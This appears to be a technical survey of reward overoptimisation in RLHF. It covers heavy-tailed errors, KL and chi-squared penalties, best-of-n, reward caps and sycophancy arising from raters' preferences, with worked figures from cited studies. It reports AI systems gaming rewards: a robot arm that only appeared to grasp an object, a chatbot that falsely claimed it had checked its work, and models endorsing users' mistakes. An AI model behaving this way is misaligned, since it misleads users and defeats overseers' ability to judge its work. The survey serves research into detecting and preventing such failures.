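Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They show that the value of a KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(at) · P(error > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 is light-tailed, and exceeds 10 about once in 10^23 answers. An error that exceeds t with probability t^−2 is heavy-tailed, and exceeds 10 once in a hundred answers.

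Kwa and colleagues' main theorem applies when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. However high the target for average proxy reward and however small the KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can hardly change its average. The average proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers hardly improve, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

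The proof makes the most overrated answers slightly more common. Take the error that exceeds t with probability t^−2, pick a threshold, and raise the total probability of errors above it to 10 divided by the threshold:

| Threshold | Probability above it before | Probability after | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.60 |
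| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

In the second row, errors above 10,000 have a total probability of 0.001, so they must add at least 10 to the average error. They add about 20 because they average 20,000. For the same 0.01 nats, the average of a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by only about 0.14.

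Increasing β doesn't solve the problem when the reward is heavy-tailed. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never sample the rare answers they depend on. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the policy reaches that target, training can still raise the proxy reward by making the policy's rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary answers worse.

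### Light tails are not enough

When error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

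Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched automatically for high-scoring text, using a method developed for finding jailbreaks. The best text scored 2.24 under Starling, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, while gaining less than 0.03 points. A KL penalty would prevent this exploit because the gain is too small to justify that much divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

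If errors are light-tailed, the theory seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the independence assumption fails in practice. The features that earn a text an undeserved score may also make it worse, as when padding raises the score and tires the reader.

They also show that a proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in 190 is then mediocre but scores above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields mediocre answers with large positive errors.

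### A penalty on the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm in KL divergence with the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

where the average is again over answers the policy writes. The harmless switch to "Certainly" now costs 1, and the invented legal case costs about 100. All three policies in the table of heavy-tailed errors also cost about 100, so a rarer and larger exploit is no longer cheaper.

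There is a general reason to prefer this measure. The average size of the reward model's error on the new policy's answers is at most

√((1 + χ²) · mean squared error on the reference policy's answers)

A reward model that is accurate on familiar answers must also be fairly accurate on the new ones if χ² is small. There is no such guarantee if the mean squared error is infinite, as it is when the error exceeds t with probability t^−1.5. A chi-squared penalty would also fail in that case.

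With a penalty of β/2 times χ², the optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Probability now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as before, whereas a KL penalty allows a factor of up to 22,000.

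A simplified version of an example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, shows the difference. A policy writes a decent answer half the time, which scores 0.5, and a useless one nearly all the rest of the time, which scores 0. Once in 2,000 answers it writes a false one, which is also worthless but which the reward model scores at 1. The optimal policies are:

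| Penalty | β | Decent | Useless | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.03 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| KL | 0.15 | 94.0% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| KL | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Chi-squared | 0.15 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.1% |

With the KL penalty, a β small enough to remove the useless answers also lets the false one dominate. The chi-squared penalty prevents this, but it also slows rare improvements, because it would suppress a rare answer just as much if that answer were excellent and deserved its score. With β at 0.03, it would keep the excellent answer below 1%, while the KL penalty would make it the usual reply.

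Huang and colleagues built this idea into DPO by changing one line of the loss to use the probability ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm keeps every answer's probability above zero, as DPO's derivation requires. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won.

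| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than the margin of error, so the chi-squared version's benefit is mainly protection against a badly chosen setting. That protection is incomplete, since the chi-squared version also got worse after four passes at the higher β. It also stayed much closer to the reference policy than the other method at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from stronger restraint.

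*Correlated Proxies* reaches a similar recommendation from a different starting point. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of c on the reference policy's answers, and both gains are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

If c is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer rules out a loss.

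The paper's language-model experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, KL raised the score to 16.81 and chi-squared raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

For agents that act over many steps, it matters more whether the penalty compares individual decisions or the situations those decisions lead to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that stayed close to the original policy in each decision still produced very different blood sugar levels, because small changes added up. Penalising differences in the situations reached worked much better there. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply.

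### Pessimism in best-of-n

Best-of-n has no separate penalty, so raising n both widens the search for good answers and increases exposure to the reward model's mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper limit on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the limit shrinks roughly as 1/n. The other is √n times the reward model's root mean squared error, so an error of 0.01 contributes 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000. They also construct cases in which the actual shortfall grows at about this rate.

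Their alternative applies pessimism, which means giving uncertain options a cautious estimate of their value. It draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula. It then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − λ), so it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring answer. Because β controls the caution and n only affects how closely the procedure matches the intended distribution, more computation can't push performance below a floor that depends on β.

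In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand had a quality of −3 but a score of 8. With β at 0.12 and a large n, this method would return the flawed answer about 5% of the time, and average quality would be about 1.1. Best-of-100 averaged slightly higher, at 1.3, but best-of-1,000 averaged −1.1. A developer who somehow knew the right n could lose a little by switching to this method. Huang and colleagues' guarantee concerns the worst case, and they acknowledge that well-tuned best-of-n may sometimes be good enough.

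The method also needs more draws than best-of-n to reach its best guarantee. If the reward model's error is 0.001, the method needs about 1,000 draws, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for best-of-n's weaker guarantee. And the ideal β depends on the size of that error, which a developer doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers directly. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off. This is better evidence than agreement with another reward model, but for problems like these a developer could use an automatic check instead of a learned score.

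### Capping rewards and setting limits

Developers can also change the reward before optimising it. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If a developer caps every score at 100, an answer overrated by a million points gains at most 100, so writing it once in 100,000 answers raises the average by at most 0.001.

The cap has to apply to each answer, because capping only the average reward would still let the policy reach that average through a few extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also discard real information. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. They discuss these trade-offs but don't test them on a language model. Rescaling with log σ, as in the work on combining helpfulness and harmlessness, has a milder form of the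 same problem, since improving an answer that already scores well adds little reward.

A cap on scores also doesn't correct mistakes within the permitted range. In the false-answer example, every score was between 0 and 1, yet with β at 0.03 the KL-penalised policy wrote the false answer almost every time.

In a weighted sum of signals, a gain in one can offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. A constraint sets a limit on a fault, and the training algorithm increases the penalty for that fault for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply constraints to a model that has already learned to hack its reward. They train a new reward model to explain how preference training changed the policy, and break its score down into separate features. They then flag the features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of known examples of hacking.

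The constrained version of their method maximises the rest of the reward while limiting the average contribution of the flagged features, typically to 10–20% of its original level. After each step, the weight on the penalty changes by

step size × (current contribution − limit)

but never falls below zero. If the limit is 0.2, the current contribution 0.5 and the step size 0.1, the weight rises by 0.03. Once the contribution falls below the limit, the weight starts to fall again, so training gives up no more of the other reward than the limit requires.

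Beigi and colleagues tested this method and three related ones on a simulated case of overoptimisation, on excessive length and on needless refusals. They report less hacking, with the models' other abilities within 3% of the original. But the method needs examples of the fault, so it can't limit one that nobody has noticed. It also limits an average, so individual answers can still be bad. *Correlated Proxies* observes that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

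### Stopping early or discounting doubtful scores

With early stopping, the developer ends training when true reward stops improving, or chooses the best of several saved versions. Finding that point requires new ratings or another judge. Useful habits and exploits develop in the same run, so stopping cuts off both. The amount of improvement lost depends on how much the policy still had to learn.

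*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two during training. Its method suits a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and an error that flips the advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

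For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign. If this distance is Δ, they multiply the answer's advantage by

1 − ε/Δ

where ε sets the level of caution. With ε at 0.1, an answer with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 80% of its effect and one with a Δ of 0.1 has none. At 0.05 the factor is −1, so training pushes the answer in the opposite direction from the one its score suggests.

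The table shows how often the models' answers beat reference answers written by people, as judged by a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. The first four rows cover Reddit summaries and the last two cover general instructions.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Discounting doubtful scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
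| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, ordinary training made both models worse, but the new method improved them. On summaries, the new method made little difference to the Qwen models, and a rival method reached 78.3% with the smaller Qwen model. Discounting helped most when the reward model was trained on few comparisons, and it added almost nothing to the running time.

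With Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached its highest true reward at about 100 nats. The new method finished above that peak, so even perfectly timed early stopping of ordinary training would have done worse. But when β was only 0.001, true reward collapsed under both methods, so discounting doubtful scores did not replace the KL penalty.

Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method using the stand-in judge's verdicts. A developer would need a similarly trustworthy judge to do the same. Neither these results nor those of the chi-squared experiments on language models come from human raters.

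### Errors close to the starting point

All these methods work best on errors that are rare, extreme or uncertain. They do much less to prevent a fault that is already common in the reference policy's answers and that the reward model scores highly with little uncertainty. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are padded, and the reward model scores padded answers one point too high. With a KL penalty and β at 1, the optimal policy pads 54% of its answers, yet its divergence from the reference policy is small: 0.12 nats by KL and 0.27 by chi-squared. A cap on extreme scores wouldn't affect a one-point error, and small changes to the reward model's weights might not stop it from scoring padded answers higher.

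The developer can limit this kind of damage by optimising less, but that also gives up real improvements. The alternative is to correct the fault, for example by subtracting points from answers that merely agree with the user.

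## How does raters' liking for agreement become sycophancy?

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A KL penalty does little to prevent it, because agreeing with a mistaken user doesn't require unusual text. If a user believes that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, a reply confirming the belief can be as ordinary as one correcting it. If raters slightly prefer the confirmation, training can turn that preference into a habit.

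### How much do people reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for raters' preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant.

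No feature of a response changed the chance that raters preferred it by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Raters also preferred truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict when a user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied three datasets. A language model rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected. The last column excludes ties.

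| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. In Anthropic's data, the gap between "more" and "less" was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. The analysis didn't control for other qualities, so some of the more agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

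Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement. But they note that a reward model trained mostly on users who are right could still learn a general link between agreement and reward, then apply it to users who are wrong.

Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because they can't tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers endorsing them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts at each. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between these answers and corrections that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

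The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher in 45% of cases.

### When the rater is the user

People have more reason to want agreement when they are judging advice about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, overall, 11 chat models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

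For general advice and for statements about harmful actions, the headline figure counts only replies that clearly did or clearly didn't endorse the action. For a typical model, that left just 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either sided with them or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the chatbots were sycophantic.

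In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The replies participants preferred left them with a more one-sided view. After a sycophantic live chat, participants rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

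The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer approval to a balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on the ratings. For these ratings to produce a sycophantic model, the preference would have to persist through both the fitting of the reward model and the optimisation of the policy.

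### From raters' choices to a score gap

Shapira and colleagues analyse both steps mathematically for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Each answer either agrees with the belief or doesn't. Comparing two answers of the same kind doesn't show which kind raters prefer, so the evidence comes from mixed pairs, which contain one of each.

Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. The mixed-pair statistic is the average, over mixed pairs drawn from the reference policy's answers, of

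ln(P / (1 − P))

Under Bradley-Terry, ln(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' scores. So if Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, the statistic equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. For example, if raters choose agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, that difference is about 0.5 points.

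A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something dangerous. In log-odds, each of the nine pairs contributes 0.41 and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average gap is about −0.09, in favour of corrections.

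Real raters may not fit Bradley-Terry exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the score gap is then at least

mixed-pair statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is two percentage points, the gap can be at most 0.22 below the statistic. A statistic of 0.5 would still guarantee that agreement scores higher on average.

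They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, and a rater who does share it may think the answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when users rate answers to their own prompts, as with the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to the reward for its withdrawn GPT-4o update. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they don't test this.

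### From a score gap to behaviour

Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the share of answers that agree. Using the formula for the optimal policy, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes this share by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

Here Cov is the covariance across the reference policy's answers, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. Z is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(r/β).

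Since g is either 0 or 1, the change is also equal to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the reference policy's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ is its average among the rest.

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees with the user in 30% of its answers. Agreeing answers all score 1 and correcting answers all score 0.5. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1.65 and Z is 1.97, so the share rises by

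0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1.65) / 1.97 ≈ 0.11

Agreement therefore rises from 30% to about 41%, or to 76% with β at 0.25. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 62% of the time, so at 76% the trained model agrees more often than the raters preferred agreement.

Even the small effect in Anthropic's data could matter under strong optimisation pressure. If raters choose agreement 56% of the time, the score gap is only 0.24, but with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would go from agreeing in 30% of answers to 83%. A weak preference in the ratings therefore doesn't show that sycophancy will be weak. However, the preference would lead to sycophancy only if it holds when the user is wrong, and an average over the whole dataset doesn't establish that.

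The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy agrees half the time, and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer. So a model that confidently corrects a mistake, whatever the user believes, changes little. The table applies the same half-point gap to different starting points.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | almost 100% |
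| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.7% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence "effectively eliminates the amplification effect". The table shows that this depends on the optimisation pressure. With β at 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer over a correcting one by about 22,000, so the agreeing answer becomes more likely even if it starts at one in a thousand. Real training might never sample such a rare answer often enough to reach this optimum.

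### Average scores and exceptional answers

Under weak pressure, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change in agreement is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β

This is the mean-gap condition. If pressure is weak enough, agreement rises when agreeing answers have the higher average score. In the first example, the approximation gives an increase of 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 11.4.

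Under stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.05, so the mean-gap condition predicts that agreement will fall. When β is 2, it does fall, from 30% to 27%. But stronger optimisation raises it from 30% to 39% when β is 1, and to 97% when β is 0.5. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

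Best-of-n has a similar rule. Let U be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection changes the rate of agreement by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Here each answer's probability is multiplied by n · U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of answers that score lower, if no two answers tie. With n at 16, the factor is 13.8 for an answer at the 99th percentile of scores and about 0.0005 for one at the median. The result therefore depends on how many of the top-scoring answers agree, and hardly at all on the rate of agreement among all answers.

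### Does the gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of tests from Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. The agreeing answers scored higher slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

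The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-n to an ordinary fine-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers, which makes the prediction more impressive. A version of the fine-tuned model further trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original.

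The experiment supports the step from scores to behaviour. It doesn't test the step from raters' choices to scores, because nobody compared the reward models with the raters whose choices trained them. The 64 agreeing answers were also written under explicit instructions to agree, so they may differ from those a model would write without such instructions.

Sharma and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from a version of Claude 1.3, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often and were less influenced by the answers users suggested. The reward model scores many things besides agreement, so the effect of agreement can depend on which other features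 appear in the same answers.

The reward model still left avoidable sycophancy in place. Its choices became less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. In another test, the reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to endorse misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen by a perfect judge of truth.

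The most direct evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy comes from training with language models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote the scoring instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, it told the judge to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

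For each of 20 values, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with scoring instructions that emphasised the value and once with instructions that emphasised its opposite. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often after 1,000 steps of training with the value emphasised than with its opposite emphasised. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. But a model trained with a neutral judge also agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so the scoring instructions accounted for only a small part of the sycophancy.

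### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer:

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀))

This brings agreement back to its rate under the reference policy. If training wouldn't have increased agreement, the penalty is zero. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the corrected one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the correction interferes with the rest of the training as little as possible.

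In the example with scores of 1 and 0.5, the penalty is half a point at any β, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with a few charming answers, the penalty is zero at β = 2, about 0.4 at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 0.5. A developer who changes the optimisation pressure may therefore have to change the penalty too.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. The practical version uses one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which prevents agreement from rising on average but not necessarily on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet shown experimentally that the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty would.

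The method is also hard to implement. The developer must identify the prompts in which the user is wrong, since otherwise the penalty would discourage agreement even with users who are right. The developer must also build a detector for whether each answer agrees with the user, which is difficult because people often imply agreement by what they leave out.

Optimisation can exploit the detector just as it exploits a reward model. If the detector flags phrases such as "you're right", a policy can score highly by calling a false belief "an understandable concern" without saying it is false. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector would be noisy and that training against it could exploit its systematic errors.

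Even a perfect detector would only keep agreement at its starting level. If the reference policy already endorses 30% of users' mistakes, so will the corrected policy. How much the penalty helps therefore depends on how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training.

### Does sycophancy begin before preference training?

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) presented evidence that sycophancy originates before reinforcement learning. They gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding certain views. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of nostalgebraist's *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), sycophancy was similar after different numbers of reinforcement learning steps, including zero. Perez and colleagues suggested that pretrained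 models might learn it from websites such as Reddit, where people with similar views talk to each other.

Nostalgebraist reports a different result for OpenAI's pretrained models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes the original finding as not replicating on those models. However, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

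*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used published checkpoints to track sycophancy across the training stages of three open model families: SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In every family, the final model was more sycophantic overall than the pretrained one. In SmolLM3, most of the increase came from mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and preference training added nothing. In Tülu 3, most of it came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy questions.

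The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the pretrained models already scored high on regressive sycophancy (switching to a wrong answer under pressure), and all three model families scored lower after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained models sometimes produced malformed replies, which makes comparisons less certain. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that pretrained models rarely abandon their own correct answer when a user merely challenges it, whereas post-trained models do.

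*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested a different kind of social pressure by showing models the arguments of other AI models that had agreed on a wrong answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the pretrained version accepted the wrong answer at least as often as the version trained to follow instructions. This result is closer to Perez and colleagues' view, but deferring to a panel of other models differs from flattering a user, and raters' liking for agreement might affect the two differently.

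An early origin is consistent with the covariance theorem, because preference training can only amplify agreement that the reference policy already produces as a result of earlier training. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. The evidence therefore supports the view that earlier training produces much of the behaviour, and that preference training sometimes amplifies it and often fails to remove it.

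Recent pretrained models are also a less reliable comparison than those of 2022. Their training text probably includes many chatbot conversations from the web, so they may have learned sycophancy that came from other developers' preference training.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest date from early 2026 and now have successors. The test consists of 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, in which a user, for example, defends a doubtful claim or asks for praise. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed something it should have questioned. In a check on 299 examples, its verdict matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

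The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. This range suggests that training a chat model doesn't inevitably produce a high rate. The results don't show which training choices made the difference, because the companies publish few details and the study didn't compare versions of the same model before and after preference training.

The models agreed more when users seemed unwilling to hear objections. Across the 14 models, the average rate of agreement was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% for messages that signalled a lot.

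Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message also raised the rate of agreement, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so the figures don't measure how often this happens with real users. But many chatbots now store such information between conversations, so a developer who tests a model without it may underestimate how sycophantic the deployed version will be.

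## Do models learn to mislead their raters?

A padded answer can get a high score from a reward model even though a person reading it would notice the padding, but sometimes the person is fooled too. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

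The evaluators saw a flat image and misjudged the depth. They probably also judged quickly, since the contractors in the published experiments of Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per comparison. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because it would only have better predicted people's approval of the pose. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

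Training reinforced whatever scored well, so the robot didn't need to know anything about cameras. In the same way, the tax chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had checked its answers.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this kind of failure into a theory. A rater sees some trace of what a policy did, such as a log of messages, and guesses the rest. The rater then prefers whichever piece of work has the higher estimated value. Standard RLHF treats those choices as if the rater had seen everything, so the score it learns is

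average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is

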